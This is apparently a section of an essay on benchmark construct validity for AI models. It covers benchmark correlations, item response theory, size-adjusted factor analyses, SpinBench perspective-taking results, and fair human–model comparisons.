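Model rankings on capability benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as rankings on benchmarks with the same label, except for summarisation. Safety benchmarks labelled refusal, safety detection or bias often correlated weakly with others under the same label. Desai and colleagues note that a concept such as bias may have several parts that needn't correlate, so they don't take the weak correlations as proof of bad design.

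They also compared individual answers, using item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each item together. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*θ* − *β*)</sup>),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *β* is the item's difficulty, *α* is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones, and *c* is the chance of guessing correctly. If *c* is 0.25 and a model's ability equals the item's difficulty, the model is right 62.5% of the time. Desai and colleagues used the simplest version, in which *α* is 1 and *c* is 0.

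For each pair of benchmarks, researchers hid 20% of the answers and predicted them in two ways, giving each model either one ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. If the benchmarks measure different skills, separate abilities should predict better. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities raised AUC by an average of 0.016 when both benchmarks tested reasoning and 0.011 when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge. By this measure, reasoning and knowledge benchmarks are no more distinct from each other than two reasoning benchmarks are.

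The largest gain, 0.062, was for refusal paired with over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. This shows that the method can detect a difference between benchmarks, but not that there are two independent traits. A single trait, caution, would raise one score and lower the other, which a prediction based on one shared ability can't represent.

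To measure the effect of format, Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. Format had about twice the weight of concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they reduced format to whether a language model scored the benchmark, concept no longer helped predict the correlations. Tests of bias showed a similar pattern. The race and gender parts of one benchmark correlated more strongly than the gender parts of two different benchmarks.

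Correlations can also reveal a problem with a single benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as "Maria and John go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Someone designing a new test of cross-view integration could similarly check whether it correlates more strongly with other multi-view tests than with tests of reading small text.

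### When models improve at everything together

Two distinct skills can produce nearly identical model rankings, because newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age, even though they are different traits.

If a researcher knows each model's size, the standard formula for removing its influence is

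*r*<sub>AB·Z</sub> = (*r*<sub>AB</sub> − *r*<sub>AZ</sub>*r*<sub>BZ</sub>) ÷ √((1 − *r*<sub>AZ</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>BZ</sub>²)),

where A and B are the two skills and Z is size. If A and B correlate at 0.72 with each other, and at 0.9 and 0.8 with size, the top line is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0. All of the apparent similarity then comes from size.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of different labels doesn't account for general ability. They found the same patterns when they repeated it separately for models released before and after October 2024, but each group presumably still mixes weak models with strong ones. Their results show that the benchmarks fail to separate reasoning from knowledge in this set of models, but not that the two are one skill.

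Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to account for model size using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 language tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average correlation fell to 0.48, so size explained some, but far from all, of the correlation.

Kearns then compared several latent-factor models, which treat each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved abilities plus an error specific to the task:

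score = *l*₁*f*₁ + *l*₂*f*₂ + ... + error.

Each *f* is one of the model's abilities, called a factor, and each *l* is the weight of that ability in the task. In the plain version, one factor dominated. It explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and it rose with model size. Kearns suspected it was largely a stand-in for size. The alternative, the "structured capabilities model", lets size influence the factors and puts the scores on a logistic scale, which stretches differences near chance and near 100%. Its three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

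Changing the scale of the scores, rather than accounting for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. A version that changed only the scale gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). The number of skills that factor analysis appears to find can therefore depend on how the researcher expresses the scores. Kearns's model also predicted scores on a hidden task with less error than an earlier method (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

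In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested whether four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, which Zhu calls economic benchmarks, measure something that eight other benchmarks do not. The analysis used scores from 96 model configurations, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. Zhu found that two reasonable tests of distinctness can disagree.

The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Zhu kept a factor only if it explained more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. In units where each benchmark contributes 1, the first factor explained 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, and the second explained 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Only one factor was kept, so the economic benchmarks could not form a separate one.

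In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the economic benchmarks and the three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero. When Zhu used methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better than the three factors, although those methods were less accurate overall.

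The tests give different results because a new factor has to stand out from random noise, while much weaker patterns can improve a prediction. Neither result shows that professional work is a separate skill. Three factors also improved the predictions for the other eight benchmarks, and when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still available to predict it. Hiding all four at once would be a stricter test. Zhu recommends that designers of new benchmarks run both tests and adjust the scores for release date before the structural test. This adjustment makes sense because the first factor's scores rose with release date in this sample.

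### Changing one skill at a time

Correlations describe how existing models happen to differ. A researcher can test whether two skills are separable by changing one and checking whether the other changes too. If training on mental rotation raises a model's rotation scores in several formats but does not change its counting scores, the skills are at least partly separate, even if they correlate at 0.9 across released models. The networks trained on PureSpace, for example, learned rotation but not how to complete a cube.

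*SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built in stages that suit this approach. Its most demanding task is perspective taking, or working out how a scene looks from another position. Simpler tasks test skills that this seems to require: judging whether several pictures show the same car, which of two objects is on the left, which way an object moved or turned, which picture shows it from the side, and how it would look after a given rotation. The benchmark has 51 types of question in seven groups.

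Some perspective-taking questions come in two versions. One shows only the picture, while the other also describes how the objects are arranged from the front, so the model doesn't have to work this out from the picture. The table gives chance-corrected scores, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| | From behind: picture only | From behind: arrangement stated | From the side: picture only | From the side: arrangement stated |
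|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 1.00 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

When the arrangement was stated, all four models answered every question about the view from behind correctly, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 still scored near chance on the view from the side. Reading the arrangement was therefore an obstacle for the view from behind, while for the side view these two models couldn't use the arrangement even when they had it. Correlating total scores would not have shown this difference. The perfect scores don't prove that the models imagined the scene, because the view from behind only requires swapping "front" and "back". CVT-Bench found the same contrast between half turns and quarter turns.

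Zhang and colleagues also trained two models on the simpler skills, using pictures of objects and faces, and tested them on perspective taking in generated rooms. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 30.2% to 39.8% and Qwen3-VL-4B from 34.4% to 38.9%. This is some evidence that the simpler skills contribute to the harder one, but each final figure is the model's best score at any point in training, and picking the best score tends to overstate the gain. A comparison with models trained for equally long on an unrelated visual task would show how much of the gain comes from these particular skills.

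Their correlational evidence is weaker. SpinBench scores correlated at −0.09 with MindCube, 0.10 with SpaCE-10, and 0.46 with both ViewSpatial-Bench and OmniSpatial, all of which test spatial reasoning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SpinBench captures distinct abilities. But the comparison with MindCube used only eight models, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.75 to 0.66. Low correlations with tests of related skills could also mean that one of the benchmarks is a poor measure. Evidence of discriminant validity should come with evidence of convergent validity, which here would be a strong correlation with another test of perspective taking.

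### What a human baseline establishes

A high human score shows that people can answer the items and that the answer key is mostly right. Without it, a low model score might only mean the pictures are unclear. But a high human score does not show that people and models solve the items the same way, or that a model with the same score has the same skill.

Twelve people took SpinBench. One answered all 2,599 questions in the human version and the others answered 200 each. Zhang and colleagues report the volunteers' average accuracy as 91.2% in the summary and 92.1% in the detailed results. Accuracy varied widely by task, from 98.8% on recognising the same object to 74.9% on mental rotation, so a model that scored 75% on mental rotation would match these volunteers.

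People also tended to take longer on the types of question that models answered less accurately. Across the 51 types, the correlation between people's average response time and the average accuracy of 37 models was −0.54. Zhang and colleagues consider this strong evidence of construct validity because it suggests that the benchmark measures a difficulty that people and models share.

Other features of the questions could produce the same correlation. A question with four pictures to choose from takes longer to inspect than one with two words, and it has a lower chance level, which lowers the models' accuracy. More than half of the question types belong to two groups, object recognition (4.4 seconds on average) and perspective taking (19.0 seconds), so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between those groups. Practice may also affect how long people take. On one task with faces,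 people took 17.2 seconds when the answer was a left-hand view and 6.2 seconds when it was a right-hand view, although the two should be about equally hard. A more convincing analysis would correct the models' scores for chance and look for the correlation within each group.

Comparing which items two solvers get wrong is more informative than comparing their average scores. If each solver gets 90% of items right, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Only agreement above that level suggests that they find the same items hard.

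One pair of SpinBench tasks shows how different the errors can be. Both involve identifying which way a person's head turns, from the viewer's perspective in one task and from the person's own perspective in the other.

| | Viewer's left or right (%) | Person's own left or right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 62.4 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 17 |

Averaged over the two tasks, people scored about 72% and Gemini 57%. Gemini nearly always gave the direction from the viewer's side, whichever side the question asked about, while people did better from the person's own side. The averages alone could therefore be misread as a moderate difference in one ability.

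### Fair conditions for people and models

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between what someone or something knows (competence) and what it does when tested (performance). A shortcut produces performance without competence. Test conditions can also hide competence. For example, babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands. They stare longer when researchers show them an object floating without support, which suggests that they do expect objects to fall.

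Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same care. Image classifiers that had to choose from a fixed list of labels confidently labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. People given a similar choice picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict. Researchers can also restrict the machine, for example by blurring its input as the human eye would, or give people and machines different materials suited to each.

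Sometimes a difference remains after the comparison is made fairer. Researchers who thought that chimpanzees might only lack the vocal tract for speech taught sign language to a chimpanzee, but he never mastered its grammar. Firestone gives an example from AI, the task of judging whether two shapes are the same. People learned one version of this task from six examples, while the best image-recognition network of the time remained near chance after a million examples. Eyesight and answer format could not explain the gap. The result applies to those networks and not to current VLMs.

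SpinBench's conditions favoured people in some ways. People were told after each question whether they had answered correctly, and they saw questions of the same type together, so they could improve with practice. Models had to reply with a single letter in the main test. When Zhang and colleagues let Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a model trained for physical reasoning, write out its reasoning, its chance-corrected score on views from behind rose from −0.35 to 0.30 with the picture alone, so the single-letter rule had led the test to miss some of the model's ability. On views from the side, its score rose only from −0.12 to 0.02, which makes it more likely that the model lacks that skill.

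Comparisons can also be unfair to people. A model may have trained on thousands of questions from the same templates, while a volunteer is seeing this type of question for the first time. On the head-turning task where Gemini scored 97%, some people may have misunderstood whose left the question meant, and a practice item could have corrected them. Reporting only that task would make Gemini look better than people at judging turns.

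Another risk is comparing models with an ideal person who never makes mistakes, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". To avoid it, designers need measured human scores. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that accurate claims about an algorithm depend on measuring people rigorously on the same task. People should get the same pictures, instructions and feedback as the models. If the conditions have to differ, the designer can test people or models under both sets of conditions to see how much the difference matters.
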